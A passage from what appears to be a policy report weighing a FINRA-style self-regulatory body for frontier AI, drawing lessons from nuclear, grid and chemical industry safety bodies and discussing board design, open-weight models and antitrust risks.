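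The complaint about penalties for individuals is persuasive. Member firms now get SEC review before an expulsion takes effect, while a barred broker may be out of work for months before winning an appeal. But Mirko's remedy would keep some dishonest brokers in business longer. She would therefore let FINRA ask a federal judge for an emergency order in the worst cases, much as Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department go to a judge to stop a model.

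The evidence on arbitration is harder to interpret. Customers usually have to bring claims against their brokers in FINRA's own forum rather than in court. Investors won fewer than a quarter of final hearings in 2023, 26% in 2024 and just under 30% in 2025. But many claims settle before a final hearing, and if brokerages settle the strongest ones, investors will lose most of the rest even with fair arbitrators.

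Unpaid arbitration awards are a clearer failure. In 2024, 37% of the money arbitrators awarded to customers went unpaid. PIABA (2026) cites a GAO finding that 49% of awards in 1998 went entirely unpaid. By Shaw's figures, about one in four did in 2024. That is slow progress on a problem FINRA has known about for decades.

About $80 million in awards went unpaid between 2020 and 2024. According to Financial Advisor, a fund to cover such losses might cost about $23 per broker a year. The debts belong to brokers and firms that often have no assets left, not to FINRA. But FINRA recently gave its members a $100 million rebate, which suggests that a lack of money is not the obstacle to a solution.

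There is other evidence of leniency toward firms. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labeled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting used public records of complaints and discipline to identify at least 13 that it thought deserved the label. SLCG works for securities litigation firms, so it has some interest in finding fault.

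FINRA's penalties can be too harsh for individual brokers and too lenient for large firms. A bar ends a broker's career, but a fine of several million dollars hardly affects a large bank. An AI SRO would mostly regulate very large companies, so its penalties would be more likely to be too lenient.

FINRA is now easing its demands on member firms. It has cut two kinds of requests for trading records by 50% and 70%, according to Mondaq's *FINRA President And CEO Robert Cook Provides Update On ‘FINRA Forward’* (2026). In June 2026, two outside experts gave it 24 recommendations on enforcement, many of which address firms' complaints. Under the recommendations, FINRA would consult a firm before demanding information and let the firm challenge the demand before a neutral decision-maker, according to National Law Review's *FINRA Considers Substantial Changes to Enforcement Program*. FINRA would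 also be barred from investigating some violations more than five years old.

Clearer procedures are fair to the firms and may save time for both sides. Shaw sees the wider program as "appeasement", an attempt to survive lawsuits and the Heritage Foundation's call to abolish FINRA. If she is right, political attacks can push an SRO closer to its members, because it needs their support to survive. Advance consultation would also be riskier in AI, where a developer holds nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model and could change or delete that evidence once warned.

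### Arguments for a narrower role

Graham Steele argues that an SRO can be one part of AI regulation, but only in a narrow role under public oversight. He makes this case in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (2026), an essay for the progressive Roosevelt Institute. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense.

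The financial crisis of 2008 supports his point about coverage. FINRA oversaw the brokerages of Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, but much of the risk built up in their parent companies and in mortgage lenders and insurers that FINRA did not regulate. An AI SRO might test its members' models competently and still have no power over a developer that had not joined, or over a business customer that gave a model too much freedom. But public regulators also failed badly before 2008, so the crisis supports wide coverage more than it supports trusting agencies.

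Frazier would narrow the role differently, by dividing it among several private bodies, each under an agency that already has expertise in its subject. One for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would decide which models were covered and set a minimum standard for the tests.

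These bodies could do research, write standards, test models and audit developers. The agency would decide whether to force disclosure, impose penalties or block a model, or would promptly review the bodies' decisions on these matters before they took effect. Frazier would also have Congress set deadlines for that review and decide in advance whether a model could stay in use during an appeal.

His separation of testing from punishment is sensible, since FINRA's critics object most to one private body making rules, investigating and judging. Dividing the work by subject is less convincing. A single general-purpose model can pose both cyber and biological risks, and no existing agency is responsible for preventing a loss of control. Developers would also face several examinations of the same model, and nobody might be responsible for a danger that fell between two subjects.

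### What carries over to AI

Onnig Dombalagian, a law professor at Tulane University, defended FINRA at the March hearing. In written testimony quoted by InvestmentNews, he based the case for self-regulation on the industry's knowledge of its own business, its interest in a good reputation and its ability to pay for regulation. AI developers have at least as much specialized knowledge as brokers, and more than enough money. Reputation may also matter to them, because a disaster caused by one company's model could bring strict laws for all of them.

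**The number of members** is the most obvious difference. FINRA can compare each firm with hundreds of similar ones to find unusual patterns. It can also expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, because customers have thousands of others. Expelling one of five frontier developers could disrupt the many businesses that rely on its models, so an AI SRO would be reluctant to do it. It would need milder but still serious penalties, such as suspending one model or imposing a fine based on revenue.

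A small membership also makes it easier for members to agree on weak enforcement. The Nasdaq dealers kept to their pricing convention even though many firms competed in the same stocks. But an SRO with five members could station examiners at each one all year, which FINRA could never afford to do.

Securities and frontier AI also differ in the law behind the regulator. FINRA's examiners work with statutes, SEC rules and court decisions that have built up since the 1930s, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges for fraud. No comparable federal law limits how much risk a frontier model may pose. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a government that regulates AI with laws written for other purposes, such as export controls, and proposes that Congress create a new expert agency instead.

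Even with all that law, FINRA struggles to keep its own rules current. Mirko says it has come to rely on notices and answers to common questions, some more than 30 years old, and that firms interpret this guidance differently. An AI SRO would have to write its first standards almost from nothing, so it would probably rely even more on informal guidance. Congress would need to settle the most basic matters in the statute, including which harms the body must prevent and what evidence it can demand.

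The most important difference between securities and frontier AI is whether the harm can be reversed. Securities regulation relies on regulators being able to correct many mistakes afterward, by ordering a firm to repay its customers or by recovering stolen money. A court-appointed trustee has recovered most of the money that investors put into Madoff's fraud, although it took many years. Nobody could similarly undo the harm from an epidemic that began with an AI model's help.

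FINRA's usual methods are too slow for the worst AI risks. Its examiners visit many firms only once every few years, and it often learns of problems through complaints or unusual trades, after customers have begun to lose money. An AI body would have to act earlier, as Thomas argues, and would have few past disasters to learn from. Nuclear power is a closer comparison in this respect, because its operators also have to prevent accidents that are too serious to learn from by trial and error.

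## What nuclear power, the electric grid and the chemical industry show

Nuclear power, the electric grid and the chemical industry can all cause irreversible harm. Each has a private safety body, but government backing for these bodies differs greatly. The nuclear body has no legal powers but works alongside a strong federal regulator. The grid's body can impose fines under a federal statute. The chemical industry's program had no legal powers and, for its first 15 years, required no outside checks.

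### Nuclear plants graded by their peers

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission concluded that following federal rules was not enough and urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". Nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year.

INPO sets goals that go beyond the minimum rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and lets each utility decide how to meet them. It cannot fine a utility or close a plant. INPO was evaluating each plant about once every 17 months when the GAO examined it in *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). Its inspection teams usually have about 20 members, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says it works partly because utilities lend it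 employees.

INPO grades every plant and presents the grades at a conference of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant does badly has to face the others, who know that an accident there could turn the public against their plants too.

The public does not see the grades. INPO told the GAO that publishing its reports would make staff less candid and lead utilities to aim for the legal minimum. But on about 12 occasions in two years, the NRC dropped a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the utilities privately. The GAO recommended that the NRC publish such notices anyway.

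Insurance adds to the pressure from other executives. INPO sends its reports to a utility-sponsored insurer that covers damage to plants and the cost of replacement power. Camacho (2026) writes in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that insurers use INPO's practices when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

The Price-Anderson Act also requires every reactor operator to help pay for an accident at any plant if the damage exceeds that plant's own insurance. The blogger Jack Devanney argues that INPO exists because this law made the operators insure one another. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress introduced the shared payments in 1975 and the utilities founded INPO only after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

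Unlike INPO, the NRC licenses plants and can fine them or shut them down. Its inspectors at each plant must read INPO's reports and check that the utility has told the NRC about any serious safety problem, but they are not allowed to base regulatory action on the reports. The NRC can therefore learn of a danger without INPO's reports becoming public.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on more than 100 interviews and judges INPO a surprising success. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) reports that Rees later called the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". It also reports that INPO had twice shown the NRC an INPO assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

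After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered INPO as a model for offshore drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chairman said any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation.

### What INPO caught and what it missed

No American plant has had an accident as serious as Three Mile Island since INPO's founding. Camacho cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns. But the NRC tightened its rules over the same period, and researchers can't compare members with non-members because every utility joined INPO. Even the industry's lobby, NEI, credits a strong regulator and the utilities' own safety culture, as well as INPO, in *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020).

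The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania best shows how much INPO depends on the NRC. INPO found 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in how staff did their jobs, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group. INPO's president, Zack Pate, warned the utility's leadership that staff performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need" for change.

The warnings did not work. On March 31, 1987, the NRC shut the plant down because operators were sleeping on duty. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* stresses that managers knew and tolerated it. Three Mile Island Alert reports that INPO visited again that October and found "little clearly demonstrable action" to hold senior managers accountable. The utility's president and chairman left in early 1988 after further criticism from INPO, and the plant restarted in 1989. INPO had identified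 the problem, but the utility's leaders could ignore it until the shutdown began to cost them money.

INPO, the NRC and the plant's owner all failed at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes how workers found a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel on March 5, 2002. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the lid, and only a thin steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside. The GAO called it the industry's most serious safety issue since Three Mile Island.

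The NRC had let the plant postpone a crack inspection that required a shutdown. An NRC task force later concluded that the plant, the industry and the NRC itself had failed to properly study earlier problems of this kind. Sharing such lessons between plants is one of INPO's main jobs, so INPO was partly responsible for the failure. The NRC fined the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, more than $5 million.

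In the summer of 1984, NRC inspectors examined how managers ran the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, but did not detect that the system supplying water to its steam generators could fail. It failed soon afterward. The NRC then began inspecting safety equipment in depth, and looked into management when it found a fault. Like the 1984 inspection, Google's first-stage audits would examine a developer's procedures without testing its models.

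A successful private body can also give the government a reason to do less. The NRC made ten special inspections of plant management in 1981, then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. Camacho reports that the NRC's current chair defends plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC weakens, utilities will have less reason to listen to INPO.

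INPO's influence over the industry may be weakening too. Only one of nine companies in an Energy Department pilot program for new reactors has joined INPO's program for suppliers. An adviser to another of the companies said it was too early to commit because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. Many of these startups come from Silicon Valley and have never built a reactor, so they have not seen what INPO did for the older plants.

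### How the grid's standards became law

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) began in 1968 as a voluntary council of utilities, after a large blackout in the Northeast. It wrote standards for keeping the grid stable, but no government agency could enforce them.

On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. FirstEnergy, which also owned Davis-Besse, failed to contain the problem, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. A joint investigation found that companies had broken several of NERC's standards and urged both governments to make the standards mandatory. Congress did so in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The first standards became binding in June 2007, almost four years after the blackout.

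Under the act, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) supervises NERC. A new standard normally goes through these steps:

1. NERC appoints a team, mostly from the industry, to draft it.
2. Utilities and other interested parties vote on the draft, which needs a two-thirds majority.
3. NERC's board adopts the standard and sends it to FERC.
4. FERC approves the standard or sends it back. It cannot rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to change it or to write a standard on a new subject.

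NERC can enforce an approved standard under FERC's oversight, and FERC can also enforce it directly (FERC, 2020). The law originally allowed fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, and adjustments for inflation have raised the limit to about $1.5 million. NERC must notify FERC of each penalty, and FERC can review it.

Actual penalties are usually far below the limit. One of the largest, in 2019, was $10 million for 127 violations of security standards. NERC withheld the company's name to avoid helping attackers, though press reports identified it as Duke Energy. If an AI body also withheld names, customers would not know which developer to avoid.

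### Nineteen months from an attack to a standard

On April 16, 2013, someone fired about 150 rifle rounds at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. Repairs took almost a month, according to Power Magazine. The attack exposed a gap in NERC's mandatory standards, none of which covered protecting substations against gunfire.

| Stage | Time taken |
|---|---|
| From the attack to FERC's order for a standard | Almost 11 months |
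| From the order to NERC's deadline | 90 days |
| From the deadline to FERC's approval | About five and a half months |

For most of the first stage, neither FERC nor NERC took steps to require anything. A former FERC chairman discussed the attack in press interviews in February 2014, and four senators then asked whether the grid was safe, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. On March 7, FERC issued its order, *Reliability Standards for Physical Security Measures* (2014). Grid companies would have to identify their critical sites, assess the threats to them, and carry out a security plan. The National Law Review notes that someone independent of the company would have to verify the results.

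NERC met the deadline, and in July FERC proposed to approve the standard. After receiving 33 sets of comments, FERC approved it on November 20 in *Order No. 802* (2014). Companies did not have to comply until October 2015, two and a half years after the attack.

FERC also ordered a change to NERC's draft standard, which covered sites whose loss could cause "widespread" instability. The word was too vague, and a company might have interpreted it narrowly and left a vulnerable site off its list. FERC had proposed letting government officials add sites to a company's list, but dropped the idea after receiving comments on it.

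The example supports part of the case for an SRO. Industry experts wrote a technical standard in under three months, faster than most agencies could have. But they did so because the supervisor gave them a deadline, and NERC had produced nothing similar on its own in the 11 months before that. Thomas's plan to let an AI supervisor demand a rule by a set date addresses this problem.

Without such pressure, NERC can be very slow. After a freeze cut power in Texas and neighboring states in February 2011, NERC relied mainly on voluntary guidance for protecting power plants against cold. A worse freeze in February 2021 left more than 4 million Texas homes and businesses without power. Mandatory cold-weather standards took effect only in April 2023, 12 years after the first freeze. An AI body would need to require known precautions much faster.

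### Responsible Care and the companies that did not improve

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the American chemical industry was already falling. In 1989 its main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, created a program called Responsible Care and required all members to adopt it.

The program had six codes containing more than 100 practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. The codes set no minimum level of performance. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company set its own targets. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and their chief executives signed the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could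 expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled any by the time King and Lenox studied the program.

King and Lenox tested whether members reduced their pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, in which plants must report their emissions of listed chemicals, for 1987 to 1996. Their data covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, of which 130 belonged to the program in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They compared the companies in four steps:

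1. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
2. They estimated how much pollution to expect from each plant, given its number of employees and its part of the industry.
3. They subtracted the expected figure from the actual one, and averaged the results for each company, giving larger plants more weight.
4. They compared how much members and non-members improved from one year to the next, allowing for differences such as size and how well the public knew the company.

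Members were dirtier than similar companies when the program began, and they then improved more slowly. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox looked only at changes within each company over time, but that test was weak because few companies joined or left during the period. Together, the results suggest that membership did not speed up improvement, though it may not have slowed it down either.

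Total toxic emissions from the industry fell by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could point to large reductions. Without data on non-members, nobody would have noticed that the program had not caused them.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, better accounted for the possibility that companies joined because their pollution was unusually hard to reduce. Political pressure at a New Jersey plant, for example, might persuade a company to join, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the program. Researchers can then see whether membership changes pollution in Louisiana, where that pressure did not exist. The study applied this method to 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found no reduction on average. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution rose by 7% to 9% relative to similar plants, and the published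 article put the rise at 15.9%.

The same researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, reached a more favorable result on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they estimated that membership cut serious accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The evidence is not strong, because the data included only 304 accidents and another method gave a reduction of 0.66 per 100 plants. Membership had no clear effect on fatal accidents.

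Their explanation is that preventing accidents often saves a company money on insurance and legal costs, and closer attention from managers can prevent many of them. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and much of the benefit goes to other people. AI developers would similarly have good reasons to fix faults that anger customers or lead to lawsuits. They would have less reason to pay for precautions against a rare catastrophe that would mostly harm people who are not their customers.

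Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry was answering its critics with a new management system and outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification by an independent third party. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010 in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found that certification had no significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* found that it had no average effect on emissions at 821 plants.

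Certification may have failed because the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a system for managing its risks, and the program still set no targets for results. The White House Accord's audits could fail in the same way unless the standards due in January are demanding.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

| | INPO | NERC since 2005 | Responsible Care before 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
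| Public backing | The NRC inspects plants and can close them | FERC approves standards and can order new ones | General safety and environmental law, but no supervisor |
| Sanctions | Low grades and pressure from peers and insurers, with NRC penalties behind them | Fines of up to about $1.5 million per violation per day | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 |
| Shared liability | Every operator pays toward a major accident | None | None |
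| Secrecy | Grades and reports are confidential, but the NRC can read the reports | Standards are public, but some details of security violations are not | Companies graded themselves, but emissions were public by law |
| Result | Probably safer plants, with serious failures at Peach Bottom and Davis-Besse | Enforceable standards that can take years to appear | No faster reduction in pollution, and probably fewer accidents |

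King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation needs penalties from "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in protecting it. The NRC fills this role for INPO. CAISI has some of the necessary knowledge but cannot impose penalties. SAFA, as its founders currently plan it, would resemble Responsible Care more than INPO.

Frontier AI clearly meets the condition of having **few firms**. About five companies could watch one another closely, and each would know that its conduct affected whether the body survived. This advantage would shrink if many developers reached the frontier, as INPO's trouble with reactor startups suggests.

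AI only partly meets the condition of shared reputational harm. A disaster could bring strict laws for every developer, but a smaller failure might just send customers to a competitor. The Price-Anderson Act requires nuclear reactor operators to pay into a shared pool if one of them has an accident whose damages exceed its insurance, and AI developers have no equivalent. Congress could create a similar pool for AI, which would give each developer a financial reason to check the others.

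Fear for an industry's reputation is not enough to make self-regulation work. Chemical companies had that fear after Bhopal. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of what its members do. AI companies already spend heavily on lobbying and public relations, so they could easily do the same.

AI differs most from nuclear power in how intensely its developers compete. When the utilities founded INPO, most had a monopoly in their own area and state regulators set their prices, so one utility could show another how to run a reactor more safely without losing customers. An AI developer that shares a safety method may show its rivals how it trains its models. Many nuclear plants later had to compete in wholesale electricity markets but stayed in INPO, so rivalry may do more to prevent such a body from forming than to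 break it up.

**AI has no agreed measure of safety.** Nuclear operators can count unplanned shutdowns and workers' exposure to radiation, and grid operators can count power failures. These figures are incomplete, as Davis-Besse showed, but they let INPO and the insurers compare plants. Nobody has a similar figure for how likely an AI model is to help with a biological attack or escape its developer's control. Test scores are a poor substitute, since they depend on how much computing power the tester uses.

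Insurers could not easily set premiums on that basis, and chief executives could dismiss a bad grade as a matter of opinion. Outsiders would also struggle to check the body's work. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because federal law made members and non-members publish the same emissions data. AI developers have no such duty, so a private body could report progress every year and outsiders could not tell whether it had made a difference.

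## Industry control, competitors and antitrust law

Without an agreed measure of safety, whoever writes the rules for frontier AI has a lot of freedom. Developers could write rules so weak that they hardly have to change anything, or so expensive to follow that smaller rivals cannot comply.

### Weak rules and costly rules

Capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it regulates instead of the public, usually produces weak rules. The members of an AI SRO would supply most of its technical knowledge, much of its money and nearly half of its board. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), calls big tech's attempts at self-regulation "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Members can also influence which dangers the body looks for. Tech Policy Press argues that Google's plan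 helps define "what counts as an AI problem".

A small membership increases the risk of industry control. With five members, each would pay about a fifth of the budget, and in a voluntary body such as SAFA any of them could threaten to leave over a rule it disliked. Compulsory membership makes that threat much weaker, but a developer could still lobby Congress to cut the SRO's powers, or keep its best engineers off the drafting committees. A levy on computing power would reduce each member's influence over the budget, but the SRO would still need members' engineers to help draft its rules.

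Costly rules can benefit the largest developers because they burden smaller competitors more. If audits, lawyers and secure facilities cost every developer $50 million a year, they would take up 1% of a large company's $5 billion development budget but a quarter of a start-up's $200 million budget. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complex certification process.

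A dispute over electrical wiring shows how companies can use a safety standard against a competitor. In 1980 a private association voted on whether its widely used electrical code should approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires. Makers of steel conduit argued that plastic was a fire hazard and recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against it. The proposal lost by four votes. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the steel conduit makers were not immune from antitrust liability.

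Rules can also be both weak and costly. A rule that required every developer to produce hundreds of pages of documents, but not to meet any particular level of safety, would burden start-ups and barely affect the leading companies.

### Who chooses the board

Thomas thinks the make-up of the board may be the most important choice in designing an SRO. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, and he would similarly give independent governors, who could have no material business relationship with a member, a majority of two or three seats. Axios reported that Hassabis also wants an independent majority, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor. Thomas cares less about scientific distinction and wants governors who are good at confronting powerful companies, more like activist investors than eminent professors.

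Under his plan, a nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor. The candidate would then need the support of most of the industry governors and most of the sitting independent ones. The supervisor could veto the choice. Governors would serve staggered terms longer than a president's four-year term, and only the board could remove them.

Approval by both sides should produce governors whom the industry respects, but it also lets the industry reject strict candidates. On a board with 11 independent and 9 industry governors, any five industry governors could block a candidate. If they blocked the replacements for two departing independents, the board would be split nine to nine. Thomas proposes no way to break this deadlock. Letting departing governors stay until the board chooses their successors would remove the incentive to cause one.

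Members would elect the industry governors, so no developer would have a permanent seat from which to push for rules that favored it. Thomas accepts that each founding company may need its own seat until membership reaches a number set by law. With only about five frontier developers, that could take years. Some members also own shares in others. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a newsletter article by aicentral. Thomas relies on the independent majority to outvote such alliances.

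| Safeguard | Main fear it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent majority | Weak rules | Governors may rely on members for information or come to share their views |
| Approval of independent governors by both sides | Costly rules from hostile or unqualified governors | The industry can block strict candidates |
| Elected industry seats | Rules that favor one developer | Allied members can win several seats, and outsiders have no vote |
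| Supervisor sets the membership threshold | Members moving the line to burden rivals or spare themselves | Members still help to draft the rules |
| Standards written without industry money | Weak rules | Somebody else has to pay |
| Long-term funding tied to access to models | Threats to withdraw money or cooperation | Companies regain leverage when the agreement ends |

### Money and access before seats

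The last two safeguards come from Nguyen and colleagues, who doubt in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that a public majority on the board is enough. They compare an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies, which took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also describe a fear of "composition drift", in which public governors' conflicts of interest gradually turn the board away from the public's priorities.

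The podcast *How to Design a Better AI Regulator* (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) continues the argument. In it, Kat Duffy, one of the article's authors, says that public and industry members may have the same incentives, so counting each group's seats proves little. Her example is a public member from a state that depends on the industry. FINRA's public governors do not represent states, but a professor whose laboratory relied on a developer's free computing power would have a similar conflict.

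Their main remedy is to keep the industry's money out of the work of defining "safe", which would apparently rule out both dues and a levy on computing power. Philanthropy or Congress would have to fund that work instead, and unreliable funding from Congress was a reason for proposing an SRO.

They would also combine multiyear funding with guaranteed access to models, including unreleased ones, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. Public interest groups would have seats on the board, as would allied governments, which might otherwise distrust an American body funded by American companies. This would make the board harder for developers to control, although an allied government may have its own AI companies to protect.

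Vinh Nguyen said on the podcast that the board's make-up could wait until funding, staff and access were settled. Thomas puts much more weight on the board. Nguyen's order seems better for a body with so few members, because even a fully independent board could not judge a model its staff had not been able to examine. But companies will be deciding who gets the first board seats at about the same time, and the people they choose may be hard to remove later.

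### Start-ups and foreign developers

Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would spare small developers the cost of testing, but a start-up that reached the frontier would have to follow rules that its larger competitors had helped write. Thomas wants the threshold to include start-ups that train frontier models, so that they would at least have a vote. Hassabis would give the open-source community some representation on the board, but it would still be a minority.

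Under Thomas's plan, foreign developers would have to meet the SRO's rules but could not vote or hold board seats. He argues that Congress would never let a Chinese company test Mythos's hacking abilities or vote on rules for models used in the United States. Foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing.

His proposal would also exclude companies from friendly countries, such as Canada's Cohere. Its co-founder, Aidan Gomez, objected in September to rules from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Thomas's SRO would have a supervisor and independent governors, which partly answers Gomez's objection, but Cohere would still have no vote.

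An American body cannot easily make a Chinese developer submit a model for testing. Thomas would therefore regulate the American companies that offer closed foreign models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. Cloud providers, resellers and other businesses could not give customers access to such a model until the SRO had certified the version they offered.

Thomas admits that a determined person could still reach a foreign model over the internet. He accepts this because businesses account for most of the use and much of the risk. But someone planning a cyberattack has a strong reason to get around the rule, so it would do more to prevent accidents in ordinary business use than to stop deliberate attacks.

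Certification would also give American developers some influence over whether a foreign competitor could enter their market. If they wrote a test that suited their own methods, a safe foreign model might fail it. A right of appeal to the supervisor would be especially important here, and both the foreign developer and the American company selling its model should have that right.

### Models that anyone can download

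Thomas would keep open-weight models out of the SRO's hands, so companies that sell closed models would not be judging free alternatives. The supervisor would regulate them through a registry:

1. The supervisor tests an open-weight model at public expense and registers it if it passes.
2. If the model fails, someone can propose a fix and pay for another test.
3. Companies in the United States may deploy only registered models.
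4. Each company declares, under threat of a penalty, that it has not retrained the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

The registry would spare a hundred companies from each testing the same model. But public testing needs government funding, and a long queue at an underfunded supervisor would have the same effect as a ban. Thomas sets no deadline for a decision. The company's declaration would also be hard to check, because the supervisor could not see how every business had altered its copy.

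TechCentral notes that nobody can take back a model's parameters once they are published. An individual could keep running an unregistered model on a private computer, in the United States or elsewhere. The registry therefore controls commercial use much better than it controls possession.

Thomas's plan is also unclear about which body would oversee an American company that trains a frontier model and publishes its parameters. His threshold would make the company a member of the SRO, but he says that businesses deploying open-weight models would answer to the supervisor rather than join the SRO. Congress would have to decide which body could stop the release, because a check on deployment would come too late.

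Some supporters of open models reject the idea that restricting them makes people safer. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, argues that security comes from broad access, not technological barriers. His argument is most persuasive for cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix their own weaknesses. It is much less persuasive for biological weapons, because people cannot protect themselves from a new disease as quickly as they can update software.

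Nguyen suggests treating a model's capabilities and its spread as separate problems. A body like FINRA could measure what a model can do and inform decisions about the model's spread, but he does not expect the body to control it. Google proposes that each country eventually test its own developers' models and accept other countries' approvals. The United States could probably agree to this with Britain or Japan much sooner than with China.

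### Ferguson's objection

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspects that the leading developers want regulation to protect them from competition. "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge," he said on September 15. He was especially suspicious of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, which he compared to "moat digging". Ferguson said he was giving his personal opinion, and he did not name Anthropic, whose chief executive had just called for such an exemption.

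The Federal Trade Commission chairman described competition among developers of large language models as "pretty ferocious" in August, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He pointed to almost weekly releases and to signs that competitive models were becoming cheaper to build. He was more worried about monopolies in chips, energy and construction.

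If Ferguson is right, new rules could harm a market that works well for customers. But frequent releases also worry people who think that developers test their models too quickly. His objection is a better reason to examine who gains from each rule than to have no rules.

### What developers may do together

The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually apply the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harm. But they treat some agreements between competitors, including those that simply fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing these effects. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could see a joint slowdown in AI development as a limit on output.

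| What developers do together | Antitrust risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share details of attacks, security flaws and defenses | Low | It helps each company protect its products without revealing prices or plans |
| Write common safety tests or a format for reporting incidents | Usually low | Each company still decides when to release its models |
| Require certification that a rival cannot get | Depends on the reasons and the procedure | The standard may exclude a safe competitor |
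| Exchange release dates or plans for training | Higher | Companies can use the information to avoid competing |
| Agree to delay releases or limit the computing power used in training | Highest | The agreement restricts what customers can buy |

An agreement of the last kind may violate antitrust law even if the developers have good intentions. An engineers' association banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defense in 1978 because it amounted to arguing that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to slow down because their race was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

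OpenAI says it needs no antitrust waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety* reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, compared the talks to safety cooperation between airlines. But Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Both could be right, because designing a common test is probably lawful already, while Amodei's proposals include limits on training that are much harder to defend under antitrust law.

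Lehane's claim is less reassuring now that OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed shared limits on models. An agreement among developers not to train past a certain point would go well beyond talking about safety.

On September 18, AI subscribers filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). The complaint cites Amodei's essay calling for "coordinated pacing" and rival executives' public support for it. A signed limit on training would be much stronger evidence of an agreement than that support, which is weak evidence. Plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can usually collect three times their losses.

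### Ways to protect cooperation

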